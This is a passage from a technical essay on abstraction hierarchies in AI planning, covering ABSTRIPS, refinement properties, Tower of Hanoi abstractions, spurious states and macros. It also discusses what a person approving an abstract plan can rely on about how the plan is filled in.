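# Abstraction hierarchies in AI planning and what they guarantee about refinement

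## What an abstract plan is and what it can promise

In AI planning, a program called a planner is given a starting situation, a goal and a list of actions an agent can take, and it searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. An abstraction hierarchy is a series of versions of one such problem, ordered from heavily simplified to fully detailed. The planner solves the simplest version first and uses the solution as an outline for the next. Bäckström and Jonsson, in *Bridging the Gap Between Refinement and Heuristics in Abstraction*, trace the idea to the General Problem Solver of 1959 and credit ABSTRIPS, a 1974 planner, with pioneering its use in planning.

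Builders do something similar when they settle the layout of a house before choosing where the sockets go. Knoblock (1994) uses this example in *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* to make the point that dividing the work into stages is only useful if choosing the sockets never forces a change to the layout. The owner who signs off the layout also depends on this, because they want the walls they agreed to.

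### Two rooms and a door

In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang explain the vocabulary with a robot that can move between two rooms through a door. A literal is a single fact or its negation, such as "the robot is in room 1" or "the door is not open". A state is a collection of literals that describes the world at one moment. The robot can be in either room and the door can be open or closed, so this world has four states.

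An operator is an action described by its preconditions (what must be true before it) and its effects (what it makes true or false). The robot has three operators.

| Operator | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| go-between-rooms | robot is in the room it leaves; door is open | robot is in the other room | robot is in the room it left |
| open | door is closed | door is open | door is closed |
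| close | door is open | door is closed | door is open |

The original table also lists permanent facts, such as the fact that the door connects these two rooms. It has no precondition on the robot's position for opening or closing the door, so the robot can do either from anywhere.

A goal is a partial description of a state, and a plan is a sequence of operators. The plan is correct if every operator's preconditions hold when the robot applies it and the goal holds at the end. Suppose the robot starts in room 1 with the door closed and must finish in room 2 with the door closed. The plan "open, go, close" is correct, and no shorter plan is. It is a concrete plan, ready to execute, because it includes every detail in the model.

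Bacchus and Yang leave the door out of the problem by giving each literal a number, called its criticality. Permanent facts get 2, the robot's location gets 1, and whether the door is open gets 0. At level 1 the planner ignores every precondition ranked below 1, along with the part of the goal that concerns the door. Going to room 2 then requires only that the robot be in room 1, so the single step "go" solves the whole problem. This plan is complete and correct at level 1, but it would fail immediately in the actual building because the door is closed.

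An abstraction level is a version of the problem defined by the literals it keeps. Bacchus and Yang drop the other literals from preconditions and goals but leave the operators' effects alone, while Knoblock removes them from states and effects too. Under both schemes, a plan that works at a more detailed level also works at a more abstract one, because ignoring a requirement never makes a plan harder to carry out. But a plan that works at the abstract level often fails once the removed literals are restored.

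### What counts as filling in a plan

When the planner drops from level 1 to level 0, it must consider the door again. The operator "go" requires an open door, which nothing in the plan provides, and the goal now includes a closed door. The planner treats these as two separate subproblems. It inserts "open" before "go" to solve the first and "close" after "go" to solve the second, which produces a refinement of the abstract plan.

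Bacchus and Yang show why refinement needs a definition, even though its meaning looks obvious. A planner could find an abstract plan, throw it away and start again at the detailed level, and it would still end up with one correct plan per level. If that counted as refinement, the abstract plan would save no work, and a person's approval of it would place no limits on the detailed plan.

In *Characterizing abstraction hierarchies for planning*, Knoblock, Tenenberg and Yang (1991) sought to define the relation between levels precisely. In Knoblock's 1994 version, a refinement must solve the problem at the next level down and contain all the operators of the abstract plan in their original order. Any operator it adds must help, directly or indirectly, to satisfy a precondition that the level above ignored.

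Bacchus and Yang use a slightly different test, which is easy to run by hand. They again ignore the low-ranked literals, then remove operators from the detailed plan one at a time for as long as the plan stays correct. If this leaves the abstract plan, the detailed plan refines it. For "open, go, close", ignoring the door makes "open" and "close" unnecessary, which leaves "go".

"Open, close, open, go, close" also passes the test. Its first two steps cancel out, but removing any single step breaks the plan. Without the first "open", for example, the robot has no open door to close. Bacchus and Yang accept such padding because finding whole groups of redundant operators is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. So even in a world with four states, "go to room 2" has several refinements, some of which include unnecessary door movements.

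### Why planners start from an outline

Planners use abstraction to reduce search. If a planner has b choices at each step and the shortest solution has L steps, it may have to examine about b^L sequences. With three choices and 27 steps, that is more than seven trillion sequences.

Suppose instead that a hierarchy divides the work evenly, so that each refinement makes the plan k times longer and filling any one gap takes about k operators. The top-level search costs about b^k. Its solution leaves k gaps, each costing b^k; the next level leaves k² gaps, and so on down. For n levels the total is

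b^k × (1 + k + k² + … + k^(n−1)) = b^k × (k^n − 1)/(k − 1),

and since the concrete plan has L = k^n steps, the cost grows in proportion to L when k stays fixed. For the 27-step problem with k = 3, the planner finds a plan of three steps, expands it to nine and then to 27, and examines about 351 sequences on the way. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* derives this drop from exponential to linear cost, together with a set of assumptions sufficient to produce it.

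The calculation holds only if the gaps are short and the planner can fill each one without disturbing the others. If two three-step gaps interact so strongly that the planner has to solve them together, the search covers about 3⁶ = 729 sequences instead of the 54 that two separate searches would cover. The calculation also assumes that the planner never has to backtrack across levels, which means giving up an abstract plan and looking for another. Bacchus and Yang began their study because experiments had contradicted the optimistic formula. When many abstract plans could not be filled in, using a hierarchy sometimes made the planner slower.

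Planners can also use a simplified problem without refining its solution. They search the detailed problem directly and use the length of the abstract solution to estimate the distance to the goal. Bäckström and Jonsson observed in 2013 that this approach had largely replaced refinement in planning research. It can be very effective, but it doesn't produce an outline that a person could read or approve.

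### Three promises

An abstract plan can come with three different guarantees about its refinement. They are easy to confuse because each means that the levels fit together in some sense.

One assurance is that the simplification loses no solutions. If the robot can get to room 2 with the door closed behind it, some abstract plan can be refined into the concrete plan that does it. More generally, the upward solution property means that if a concrete plan exists, every higher level has an abstract plan that can be refined into it. The property holds when the higher levels only ignore details, because removing those details from the concrete plan, along with any steps that become pointless, leaves an abstract plan at each level. A planner can then stop if it finds that a problem has no abstract solution, because the problem has no concrete solution either. Without the property, a planner that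 has tried every abstract plan without success must still search the detailed problem from scratch before it can conclude that no solution exists.

The upward solution property guarantees that a good abstract plan exists, but not that the planner has found it. If the two rooms had a second door between them and the first were jammed shut, "Go through the first door" would still be a correct plan at the level that ignores whether doors are open. It could not be refined into a concrete plan, even though the problem could be solved by using the second door. The downward refinement property (DRP) rules out such cases by requiring that, if a problem has a concrete solution, every abstract solution can be refined into one. A planner whose hierarchy has the DRP never needs to backtrack across levels.

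Even so, the DRP requires only one refinement per abstract plan and does not constrain the others. Suppose the robot has a fourth operator, "force", which opens the door and also switches off the burglar alarm. The alarm is ranked at level 1, alongside the robot's location, so the abstract plan keeps track of it. The alarm is on at the start, the goal does not mention it, and the abstract plan is still the single step "go". At level 1, the robot changes rooms while the alarm stays on. This plan can be refined into "open, go, close" or "force, go, close". Both reach the goal, and both pass Bacchus and Yang's test, because "force" is there only to open the door and becomes redundant once the door is ignored. But "force, go, close" switches off the alarm, which stays on in the abstract plan.

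Ruling out the second plan requires a property that holds for all refinements. Knoblock's ordered monotonicity is one such property. It requires every refinement of an abstract plan to leave the higher-level literals unchanged. A hierarchy that allows "force, go, close" lacks this property, even if many other refinements leave those literals unchanged.

The DRP is a "there exists" claim and ordered monotonicity is a "for all" claim, and neither implies the other. In the alarm example, the planner can find a compliant refinement, but a non-compliant one also exists, so the DRP holds and ordered monotonicity fails. If the only door is welded shut, "go" has no refinements, so it is vacuously true that every refinement respects the alarm, but the DRP fails. Knoblock states that ordered monotonicity does not guarantee that a refinement exists, and that a planner may still have to backtrack for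 that reason.

Even stronger versions of "some refinement exists" allow a concrete plan to pass through abstract states that the abstract plan omits. Bäckström and Jonsson distinguish three grades, treating an abstract plan as a series of abstract states, say room 1, then room 2, then room 4. The weakest grade requires only some concrete path from room 1 to room 4, by any route. The middle grade requires a path that visits all three rooms in order. The strongest requires that, whichever concrete state one picks for each room (door open or door closed, for instance), a path connects each state to the next. A robot that visits room 3 between rooms 1 and 2 can still satisfy all three grades.

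Compliance covers only what the abstract level mentions. The plan "go to room 2" doesn't mention the door. If the goal doesn't either, "open, go" is a fully compliant refinement, even though it leaves the door open. Someone who cared about the door would have needed a less abstract plan to approve.

### The planner's needs and the approver's

A planner relies mainly on guarantees of existence, which establish that a solution can be reached from the top level and that the current abstract plan is not a dead end. If one refinement is poor, the planner can discard it and try another, losing only computing time. Ordered monotonicity also helps because the planner doesn't have to repeat work that later refinement leaves intact, and Knoblock proposed the property for that reason.

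A person who approves an abstract plan in order to limit what happens is in a different position, because the planner chooses the refinement, on grounds such as which one its search reached first. The owner of the alarm needs the claim about every refinement, since the robot may execute a non-compliant one even when a compliant one exists. The owner also has some interest in the DRP, because when an approved plan cannot be refined, the planner backtracks to a different abstract plan that nobody has approved.

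The alternative is to check the details as they come, which approving an outline was supposed to make unnecessary. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 production systems in which a language model acts through software tools, and found that 15 ask a person to approve individual operations while the agent runs. They write that a single request to reorganise some login code can trigger dozens of approval prompts, and that people stop reading them.

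In plan mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads files and proposes changes, and in most sessions it cannot edit anything until the user accepts the plan. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, accepting also moves the session into a new permission mode, which the user picks at the same prompt. One choice has the user review every edit. Another normally hands the review to a second model, which blocks, among other things, actions that go beyond the user's request. The text of the plan is the same in both cases, but the user checks compliance under the first choice, while under the second it depends on how well the reviewing model judges each action.

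## ABSTRIPS: ranking preconditions by importance

The two-room robot example used criticalities chosen in advance. In 1974 Earl Sacerdoti built ABSTRIPS, the first planner to compute part of such a ranking automatically. ABSTRIPS extended an earlier planner, STRIPS, and its best-known test world has a robot that moves boxes between rooms, opening and closing doors as needed.

### From a rough order to criticalities

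The user first gives ABSTRIPS a partial order that roughly ranks kinds of literal by importance. For the robot, a door's status might rank above standing next to something. As Knoblock describes the procedure, ABSTRIPS then examines each operator's preconditions and puts at the highest level any that no operator can change, such as which rooms a door connects. For each remaining precondition, it assumes that everything higher in the user's order holds and looks for a short plan to make the precondition true. If it finds none, it puts the precondition in the second-highest level. Otherwise, it treats the precondition as a detail and uses the user's order to choose a lower level for it.

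For the robot's world this produces four levels, numbered here from 3 down to 0.

| Criticality | Preconditions | Why they are there |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | permanent facts, such as which rooms a door connects and which boxes the robot can push | no operator changes them |
| 2 | all "in room" preconditions; some about door status and about being next to something | no short plan achieves them |
| 1 | the remaining preconditions about door status | a short plan achieves them |
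| 0 | the remaining preconditions about being next to something | a short plan achieves them, and the user ranks them lowest |

Door status appears at two levels because ABSTRIPS ranks preconditions separately for each operator. But it assigns every changeable precondition that fails the short-plan test to the same level, and Knoblock points out that most of the planning work then happens at that level.

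### Filling in the plan, level by level

ABSTRIPS first plans with only the most critical preconditions. Once it has a complete plan, it restores the next rank of preconditions and inserts operators to satisfy them, repeating this until all the preconditions are restored. Sacerdoti called this length-first search, because the planner works out the whole length of the plan at one level before going down to the next. Yang, Tenenberg and Woods, in *Abstraction in Nonlinear Planning*, compare it to planning a trip from Toronto to a conference in Sydney. The traveller settles the flights first, ignoring the need to get to the airport, and then works out how to cross each city.

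ABSTRIPS drops only preconditions and keeps effects and goals whole at every level, whereas Bacchus and Yang also drop the low-ranked parts of the goal. Such choices can matter a great deal. In *Abstracting Abstraction in Search with Applications to Planning*, Bäckström and Jonsson analysed two variants of ABSTRIPS whose definitions look almost the same and found that their computational properties differ fundamentally.

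ABSTRIPS keeps every goal at the abstract level, which causes trouble in a seven-room problem that Knoblock works through. The robot must put box A in room 1 and box B in room 6, close the door between rooms 1 and 2 and the door between rooms 5 and 6, and finish in room 3. At the abstract level, no operator requires an open door, but the two closed doors are still goals. ABSTRIPS therefore plans to move box A into room 1, close the door and then take the robot out through the closed door. At the next level down, the robot has to open that door, which undoes a goal the abstract plan had already achieved. The planner must then find a different abstract plan or add steps to close the door again.

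Knoblock ran this problem on PRODIGY, a planner that can work with or without a hierarchy. Without one, PRODIGY took 14.5 seconds and searched 259 nodes. With the ABSTRIPS levels, it took 83.0 seconds and searched 1,631 nodes, but its plan was shorter, at 19 steps instead of 25. With levels from ALPINE, Knoblock's own system, it took 10.2 seconds and also found a 19-step plan. Over 200 random problems, the ABSTRIPS levels again made PRODIGY significantly slower but improved its plans. Knoblock concedes that the comparison is not entirely fair. PRODIGY follows one line of search to its end before trying another, so it loses a lot of time on a bad abstract plan. STRIPS always continued from the most promising point and would probably have lost less.

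### Why leaving out preconditions loses no solutions

Even a badly chosen ranking has the upward solution property. This property is due to Josh Tenenberg, who formalised a more general kind of abstraction that removes whole kinds of literal from the problem, and who wrote the chapter *Abstraction in Planning* (1991). The proof below simplifies the one by Yang and colleagues.

Suppose that the operators a₁, …, aₙ form a correct concrete plan that leads through the states s₀, …, sₙ. Let P(a) be the preconditions of operator a, and let Pᵢ(a) be those with criticality i or higher. Because the plan is correct, P(aⱼ) holds in sⱼ₋₁ for every step j, and so does its subset Pᵢ(aⱼ). ABSTRIPS does not change operators' effects, so at level i the plan leads through the same states and ends in sₙ, where the goal holds. The plan is therefore also correct at level i.

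Once the abstraction drops some preconditions, a correct concrete plan may still contain steps that served only those preconditions. A procedure that works backwards from the goal identifies the steps to keep. For each goal literal, it keeps the last step that made the literal true. For each remaining precondition of a kept step, it keeps the last earlier step that made that precondition true, and it repeats this until it finds no new steps. Yang and colleagues call the kept steps justified. Removing the others leaves a correct abstract plan, which the concrete plan refines. If a justified step needs literal p, then either p was true from the start or the plan still contains the step that last made it true. Nothing made p false in between, because the original plan was correct, and removing steps cannot make p false.

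Yang and Tenenberg, in *ABTWEAK*, illustrate this with a robot that picks up a box, goes to a door, sets the box down, opens the door, picks the box up again and goes through. They explain that if the planner ignores whether the door is open, the robot no longer needs to free its hands, so setting the box down and picking it up again also become unnecessary. But if picking up a box requires empty hands, the backward procedure removes only the opening of the door. It keeps the second pick-up because that is the last step that puts the box in the robot's hands, so it must also keep the setting down, which emptied the hands, and the first pick-up. The resulting plan is correct, but the robot needlessly sets the box down and picks it up again at the door. Knoblock notes that Fink later tightened the definition to exclude plans that achieve a condition, undo it and achieve it again.

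The upward solution property lets a planner give up on a problem that has no abstract solution. Inferring a concrete solution from an abstract one would require what Tenenberg called the downward solution property. Knoblock explains that this property is hard to guarantee when a planner abstracts by leaving out details, because operators then apply in situations where they would actually fail.

### Protecting what the abstract plan achieved

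The upward solution property gives little guidance on how the planner should fill in the details. Knoblock (1990), in *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning*, proposed a monotonicity property as a heuristic for judging abstractions, and Knoblock and colleagues then formalized the relation between levels. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, a detailed plan is a monotonic refinement of an abstract plan if it solves the problem at its own level and if ignoring the restored preconditions again and keeping only the justified steps leaves exactly the abstract plan. A hierarchy is monotonic if every solvable problem has a chain of plans, one for each level, each a monotonic refinement of the one above.

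Stripping a concrete plan as in the previous proof, then stripping each result for the next level up until the top, produces such a chain. Each plan in the chain passes the two tests by construction. This argument doesn't depend on the ranking, so every assignment of criticalities, even a random one, gives a monotonic hierarchy. Monotonicity therefore can't be used to distinguish good rankings from bad ones.

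If the abstract plan makes a literal true for a later step or for the goal, the planner can reject any refinement that inserts a step making the literal false in between. This may rule out every refinement of a particular abstract plan, but if the problem has a solution, some other abstract plan will remain. In the seven-room problem, a planner that protects "door closed" could not reopen the door, so it would have to look for another abstract plan, such as one in which the robot leaves room 1 first and closes the door from outside.

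Yang and Tenenberg's planner, AbTweak, uses this kind of protection. It combines ABSTRIPS's criticalities with Tweak, a planner that leaves steps unordered until it has to order them. Some abstract plans have no monotonic refinement, and a search for one may never end, so AbTweak can't simply commit to the first abstract plan it finds. It divides its effort between refining the plans it has and looking for new ones. A strategy called Left-Wedge gives most of that effort to the most detailed plans.

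In Yang and colleagues' experiments, protection generally improved the planner's performance, and Left-Wedge was far more efficient than plain breadth-first search when the ranking was intuitively good. In *Evaluating the Utility of Goal Protection and Search Strategies in Abstract Planning*, however, Woods, Yang and Tenenberg distinguish several versions of the monotonic property and warn that protecting some subgoals can make planning less efficient.

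This protection covers only literals that the plan uses, which leaves a large gap for a person who approves the abstract plan. If the two-room robot only has to reach room 2, "force, go" is a monotonic refinement of "go", even though it switches off the burglar alarm. No step needs the alarm and it isn't part of the goal, so the planner doesn't protect it. Ordered monotonicity would protect a high-ranked alarm, but that property, unlike the monotonic property, does not hold for every ranking.

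### Two plugs and one socket

Sacerdoti described his ranking procedure only vaguely. Knoblock (1992), in *An analysis of ABSTRIPS*, reconstructed it and found that it relies on the hidden assumption that the preconditions ABSTRIPS treats as details are independent of one another. When they are not, the hierarchy can make the planner slower.

For example, suppose a robot must cut a board in a small workshop with only one socket. It can use the power saw only if both the saw and a lamp are plugged in. It could also cut by hand, which requires the lamp and a handsaw from a store several rooms away. The user's order does not rank either plugged-in condition above the other.

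ABSTRIPS checks whether a short plan can achieve each precondition. Plugging in the lamp takes at most two steps, since the planner may first have to unplug whatever is in the socket. The same is true of the power saw, so both preconditions are treated as details. Holding the handsaw fails the test and gets a high criticality. At the abstract level, the single step "cut with the power saw" therefore solves the problem, and a planner that prefers short plans will find it first. This plan has no refinement, because the lamp and the power saw can't both be plugged in at once. The planner can keep plugging in one and unplugging the other, and unless it detects the loop, it may never return to the abstract level and find the plan that works, which is to fetch the handsaw and cut by hand.

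Later methods calculate criticalities differently. Bundy, Giunchiglia and colleagues, in *Computing Abstraction Hierarchies by Numerical Simulation*, treat the difficulty of a precondition like electrical resistance. The preconditions of one operator act like resistors in series, since the planner must satisfy all of them. Different operators that achieve the same literal act like resistors in parallel, since any one of them will do. If C(p) is the difficulty of literal p, C(o) is the difficulty of applying operator o, and a is a constant for looking up a fact in the initial state, then

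1/C(p) = 1/a + Σ 1/C(o), and C(o) = Σ C(q),

where the first sum runs over the operators that achieve p and the second over the preconditions q of operator o. The calculation starts with every precondition at a and repeats until the numbers settle. For the job of printing a file, with a = 1, permanent facts stay at 1, "printed" settles at 0.795, "plugged in" at 0.667, "power on" at 0.625 and "file loaded" at 0.619. The planner then deals with the hardest conditions first, which should reduce backtracking across levels. But the formula only combines separate difficulties. It has no term for two conditions that exclude each other, so it would miss the conflict over the socket as well.

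### Refusing a job and approving a plan

Suppose the robot has to cut the board, but there is no saw of either kind in the building. The abstract problem has no solution, so the planner can reject the job without considering the socket.

Such a refusal is justified only if the planner has shown that no abstract plan exists. Failing to find one within a time limit is weaker evidence, and Yang and Tenenberg point out that a search in Tweak may run forever when there is no solution. The test can also fail when a planner saves time by considering an operator only for its main effects. Yang and colleagues warn that, with certain rankings, a problem that has a concrete solution can then have no abstract plan that leads to it, and the planner searches the top level forever.

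If the owner has both saws and approves "cut with the power saw", the approval guarantees much less than the refusal did. The plan is correct at the abstract level and the job is possible, but the robot cannot carry the plan out. The planner has to backtrack, and it produces a new plan that the owner has never seen, to fetch the handsaw. If the store had no handsaw, the robot could not do the job at all, even though the owner had approved a correct abstract plan for it.

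## The Tower of Hanoi under three kinds of abstraction

ABSTRIPS simplifies a problem by ignoring some preconditions. A planner can also merge states that differ only in some detail, or store a sequence of moves and use it as a single step, called a macro-operator or macro. The Tower of Hanoi is small enough to work through by hand under all three methods.

The puzzle has three pegs, A, B and C, and a set of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time and may never place a disk on a smaller one. With three disks there are 27 states, because each disk can be on any peg and size determines the order within a stack. All the disks start on A and must finish on C, which takes at least seven moves. The small disk can always move. The medium disk can move between two pegs only if the small disk is on the third peg, and the large disk can move between two pegs only if both smaller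 disks are on the third.

The table shows the seven-move solution and where each move comes from under each kind of abstraction.

| Concrete move | Relaxed preconditions | Merged states | Macros |
|---|---|---|---|
| small, A to C | added in refinement | added in refinement | inside "move two disks, A to B" |
| medium, A to B | in the abstract plan | in the abstract plan | inside "move two disks, A to B" |
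| small, C to B | added in refinement | added in refinement | inside "move two disks, A to B" |
| large, A to C | in the abstract plan | in the abstract plan | in the abstract plan |
| small, B to A | added in refinement | added in refinement | inside "move two disks, B to C" |
| medium, B to C | in the abstract plan | in the abstract plan | inside "move two disks, B to C" |
| small, A to C | in the abstract plan | added in refinement | inside "move two disks, B to C" |

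### Ignoring a requirement

Suppose the planner tracks all three disks but ignores the requirement that the small disk be out of the way when a larger one moves. All 27 states remain, but the number of moves between them rises from 78 to 126, counting each direction separately. The 48 extra moves are illegal in the real puzzle.

The abstract problem has a four-step solution: medium to B, large to C, medium to C, small to C. To refine it, the planner restores the missing requirement and inserts a move of the small disk before each of the first three steps, which gives the seven-move solution.

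The abstract plan includes the small disk but gets its position wrong, leaving it on A until the last step. In the concrete plan, the small disk is on C when the medium disk first moves and on B when the large disk moves. The abstraction omits the connection between the small disk and the others, so nothing determines when the small disk should move. The planner could instead schedule its move immediately after the medium disk's first move. If refinement has to keep every abstract step, that plan needs at least nine moves, because the small disk must return to A to make its scheduled move to C.

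A person who approves the four-step plan in its better order has fixed every move of the medium and large disks and the small disk's last move. In each of the three remaining gaps, the small disk can go straight to the peg where it is needed or visit the other peg first. That allows eight refinements, even excluding those in which the small disk returns to a peg within a gap.

### Ignoring a disk

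Merging states removes the small disk from the problem. Positions that differ only in the small disk's location become one abstract state, which reduces the 27 states to nine. The resulting two-disk puzzle can be solved in three moves: medium to B, large to C, medium to C.

Holte, Mkadmi and colleagues describe the refinement procedure in *Speeding Up Problem Solving by Abstraction*. The planner starts in the real initial state and searches for moves that lead to a state where the first abstract step is legal. It makes that step, then does the same for the next one. The last step leads to a state that matches the goal at the abstract level, so the planner may still have to find moves from there to the exact goal. Here the procedure adds one move of the small disk before each abstract step and one at the end, again giving seven moves in total.

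Holte and colleagues also require that the added moves change nothing at the abstract level, so in this puzzle only the small disk may move in the gaps. An approver can therefore be sure that the medium and large disks will make exactly the three approved moves. The plan leaves the small disk's route open, and the four gaps allow 16 refinements of seven to 11 moves, again without repeated visits within a gap. The planner can always fill the gaps because the small disk is always free to move.

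The planner can abstract again by ignoring the medium disk as well. This leaves three states and a one-move plan, "large to C", which refines to three moves and then to seven.

Ignoring a different disk can make refinement impossible. In the two-disk puzzle, if the planner ignores the larger disk, the abstract plan is to move the smaller one from A to C. Refinement may then add only moves of the larger disk, before or after that step. The larger disk cannot move before it because the smaller disk is on top, and it cannot move to C afterwards because the smaller disk is already there. If the planner drops this restriction, it can move the smaller disk out of the way and finish in four moves, one more than necessary, but the smaller disk then moves three times instead of once as in the abstract plan.

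Holte, Zimmer and MacDonald measured the effect of this choice in *When does Changing Representation Improve Problem-Solving Performance?* They solved every problem that starts with all the disks on one peg. With five disks, a breadth-first search, which tries all short plans before longer ones, examined an average of 361.9 moves. Repeatedly ignoring the smallest disk reduced this to 142.0 without lengthening the solutions. With a hierarchy that ignored a larger disk instead, the search examined 328.0 moves, and the solutions passed through an average of 29.9 states instead of 21.7. *Abstracting the tower of hanoi* reports that abstraction exponentially reduced search compared with breadth-first search, which explores the whole space, but that the benefit depends largely on how much of the space the planner's search method would have explored without abstraction.

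### Storing a sequence

The macro "move two disks from A to B" stands for three moves: small to C, medium to B, small to B. A similar macro moves the two disks from B to C. The abstract plan is to move the two smaller disks to B, move the large disk to C, and then move the two smaller disks to C. The planner refines this plan by replacing each macro with its stored sequence. There are no gaps between the steps, so the planner doesn't need to search.

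Adding macros, like relaxing preconditions, keeps all 27 states and gives the planner more moves. But relaxing preconditions adds moves that the puzzle forbids, while a macro combines only legal moves. A macro therefore loses no information about the problem and only hides the intermediate states from a reader of the abstract plan.

The three-step plan has exactly one refinement, so approving it settles all seven moves. The approver still has to know the macro's definition, because the name "move two disks from A to B" omits that the small disk is placed on C along the way. This would matter to someone who wanted to keep C clear.

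### Spurious paths

When a planner merges states, it can create a path that does not exist in the original problem. Suppose no operator can move the small disk. With all three disks on A, nothing can move, because the small disk is on top. But the merged version does not change, because it allows a move whenever at least one of the underlying states does, and the medium disk can still go from A to B in the states where the small disk is on C. The planner therefore finds the same three-move plan, even though the problem can no longer be solved.

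Zilles and Holte (2010) reduce the problem to four states in *The computational complexity of avoiding spurious states in state space abstraction*. State 1 leads to state 2 and state 3 leads to state 4, but 2 does not lead to 3. Merging 2 and 3 creates a path from 1 to 4. A spurious state is an abstract state that is reachable in the abstract problem even though none of the concrete states it represents is reachable in the real one. With the small disk stuck, eight of the nine abstract states are spurious when all the disks start on A.

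An abstraction has the downward path preserving property if it creates no spurious states, whatever the starting point. Let R(s) be the set of states that the planner can reach from s, and let ψ map each concrete state to its abstract state. The property requires that, for every concrete state s,

ψ(R(s)) = R(ψ(s)).

The right side always includes the left, because every real path has an abstract counterpart. The property also requires the reverse, that if the planner can reach an abstract state from ψ(s), it can reach one of the corresponding concrete states from s. The ordinary Tower of Hanoi has no spurious states when the planner ignores a disk, because a player can get from any arrangement of the disks to any other.

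Preserving downward paths guarantees that the planner can reach the abstract destination, but not that it can follow the planned route. Zilles and Holte show that ignoring the larger disk in the two-disk puzzle has this property. Yet the same abstraction produced the one-step plan that has no refinement under Holte and colleagues' rule. Someone who approved that plan would know that the job was possible, but the planner would have to do it another way.

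Spurious states can be very common. Zilles and Holte took a problem with seven blocks and four places to stack them, which has 604,800 reachable states, and ignored what was on top of four of the blocks. This abstraction reduced the real states to 89,400 abstract ones but added 1,221,320 spurious states, including some in which four blocks had nothing under them. A standard filter that looks for incompatible pairs of facts removed all but 1,541 of the spurious states, but the states it removed were not the ones creating shortcuts.

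Avoiding spurious states completely is hard. Zilles and Holte prove that testing whether an abstraction has any is PSPACE-complete when operators describe the problem compactly, as they usually do in planning. The test is therefore as hard as any problem that can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Deciding whether a plan exists is also PSPACE-complete, so checking an abstraction for spurious states can be as hard as solving the original problem.

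Finding a suitable abstraction is also hard. If the abstraction drops whole variables, such as a disk's position, deciding whether a non-trivial one with the property exists is PSPACE-complete. If it merges values, such as by treating pegs B and C as the same, the question is NP-complete for any fixed number of variables above two. It remains NP-complete even if the input lists every state and move. These questions are no easier when only one starting state matters.

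Some abstractions are safe because the remaining operators never depend on the missing information. On a Rubik's Cube, for instance, a planner can ignore all the corner pieces because where an edge piece goes never depends on them. How the problem is described also matters. In *Downward Path Preserving State Space Abstractions*, Zilles, Ball and Holte tested a four-peg Tower of Hanoi written in a standard planning language and found that their abstractions of it were not safe.

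### How macros reduce search

In *Learning to Solve Problems by Searching for Macro-Operators*, Korf (1983) stores macros in a table with one column for each subgoal. For the three-disk puzzle, the subgoals are to put the small disk on C, then the medium disk, then the large one. Each macro may disturb the disks already on C, but it must put them back before it ends.

From the usual starting position, the program moves the small disk to C in one move. It then uses a three-move macro that takes the small disk off C, brings in the medium disk and puts the small disk back. A seven-move macro does the same for the large disk. The total is 11 moves instead of the minimum of seven, but the program does no search. The table has a column for each disk, with one entry for each of the three pegs the disk might be on, and one entry in each column is "do nothing". Nine entries therefore cover all 27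 states. In general, the number of macros is a sum over the columns, while the number of states is a product. Korf's table for the full Rubik's Cube contains 238 macros, not counting the "do nothing" entries, and solves the cube in fewer than 90 moves on average.

The program must still find the macros, and Korf argues that the amount of search this takes depends on the longest distance between two successive subgoals. He compares it to crossing a stream on stepping stones, where the widest gap between stones matters more than the width of the stream. With b choices at each move, a search across g gaps of length at most d examines at most about g × b^d move sequences, so short gaps reduce search for the same reason as in a hierarchy of abstract plans. Korf's program also searches from both ends of a gap at once, which reduces b^d to about b^(d/2). For Rubik's Cube, the longest gap was 12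 moves, while the hardest positions take more than 17 moves to solve.

In the Hanoi table, however, the longest macro is as long as the best complete solution. The large saving comes from building macros out of smaller macros, a technique Korf also uses. Once the planner can move a stack of two disks in one step, it can move a stack of three in three steps, by moving two disks, then one, then two. The same pattern works for every larger stack. With 20 disks there are about 3.5 billion states, but the planner needs only 108 macros, six for each stack size from two to 19. It can find each by searching three steps ahead. Montgomery and Durfee (1993), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, credit Korf's 1987 analysis and Knoblock's work for the drop from exponential to linear search.

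This argument assumes that somebody has already found subgoals that lie close together, and Korf left the automatic choice of subgoals to future research. His table also requires operator decomposability, meaning that an operator's effect on the whole state breaks down into effects on separate parts of it. In the Tower of Hanoi this forces the program to place the disks in order of size, smallest first. Learning the whole table takes about as long as solving one problem without it, so the table saves time only over many problems. The solutions can also be longer than necessary, by a factor of up to the number of subgoals. A planner that simply adds macros to its list of operators has more choices to consider at every step, which can cancel the saving. Knoblock, who analysed abstraction on the same puzzle, conceded that the conditions for an exponential saving would be difficult to guarantee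 in general.

### Plans with no short form

Macros can also make a long plan short enough to inspect. The 20-disk puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, which the 108 macros describe exactly. Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson show in *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations* that a computer can look up any single move in a macro plan without expanding the rest, and can efficiently check whether the whole plan works. Someone asked to approve the 20-disk plan could therefore look up move 500,000 directly.

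Many long plans have no such pattern. Bäckström and Jonsson (2011) prove this in *Limits for Compact Representations of Plans*, using a counter with n binary digits. Imagine that two buttons each advance the counter by one, but one also turns a lamp on and the other turns it off. Counting from zero to the maximum takes 2^n − 1 steps, and the planner can choose either button at each step, so there are 2^(2^n − 1) shortest plans. Identifying one of them takes about 2^n − 1 bits, which is more than a million for a 20-digit counter. No method, with or without macros, can compress all these plans to a manageable size.

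Bäckström and Jonsson show that choosing a plan with a short description, such as always pressing the first button, is unlikely to work for every problem. They turn a logical formula into a planning problem where the first action of any solution reveals whether some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. An algorithm that could quickly look up any action in some plan for every solvable problem could therefore solve an NP-complete problem, which would prove that P = NP. Even if nobody had to compute the short descriptions, their existence for every solvable problem would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that most theorists believe are distinct.

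Macros also cannot capture some patterns in plans. Bäckström and colleagues prove that some plans have a compact description that allows fast look-up of any action, but no compact description using macros.

Bäckström and Jonsson suggest explaining a long plan to a person by giving actions with the same purpose a common label. One of their plans proves that no assignment satisfies a formula by going through every assignment and identifying a part of the formula that the assignment makes false. With two labels, the plan reads "next assignment, show what fails, next assignment, show what fails". A person can understand this immediately, but can't tell from the labels which action the planner will take at each step.

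## ALPINE and ordered monotonicity

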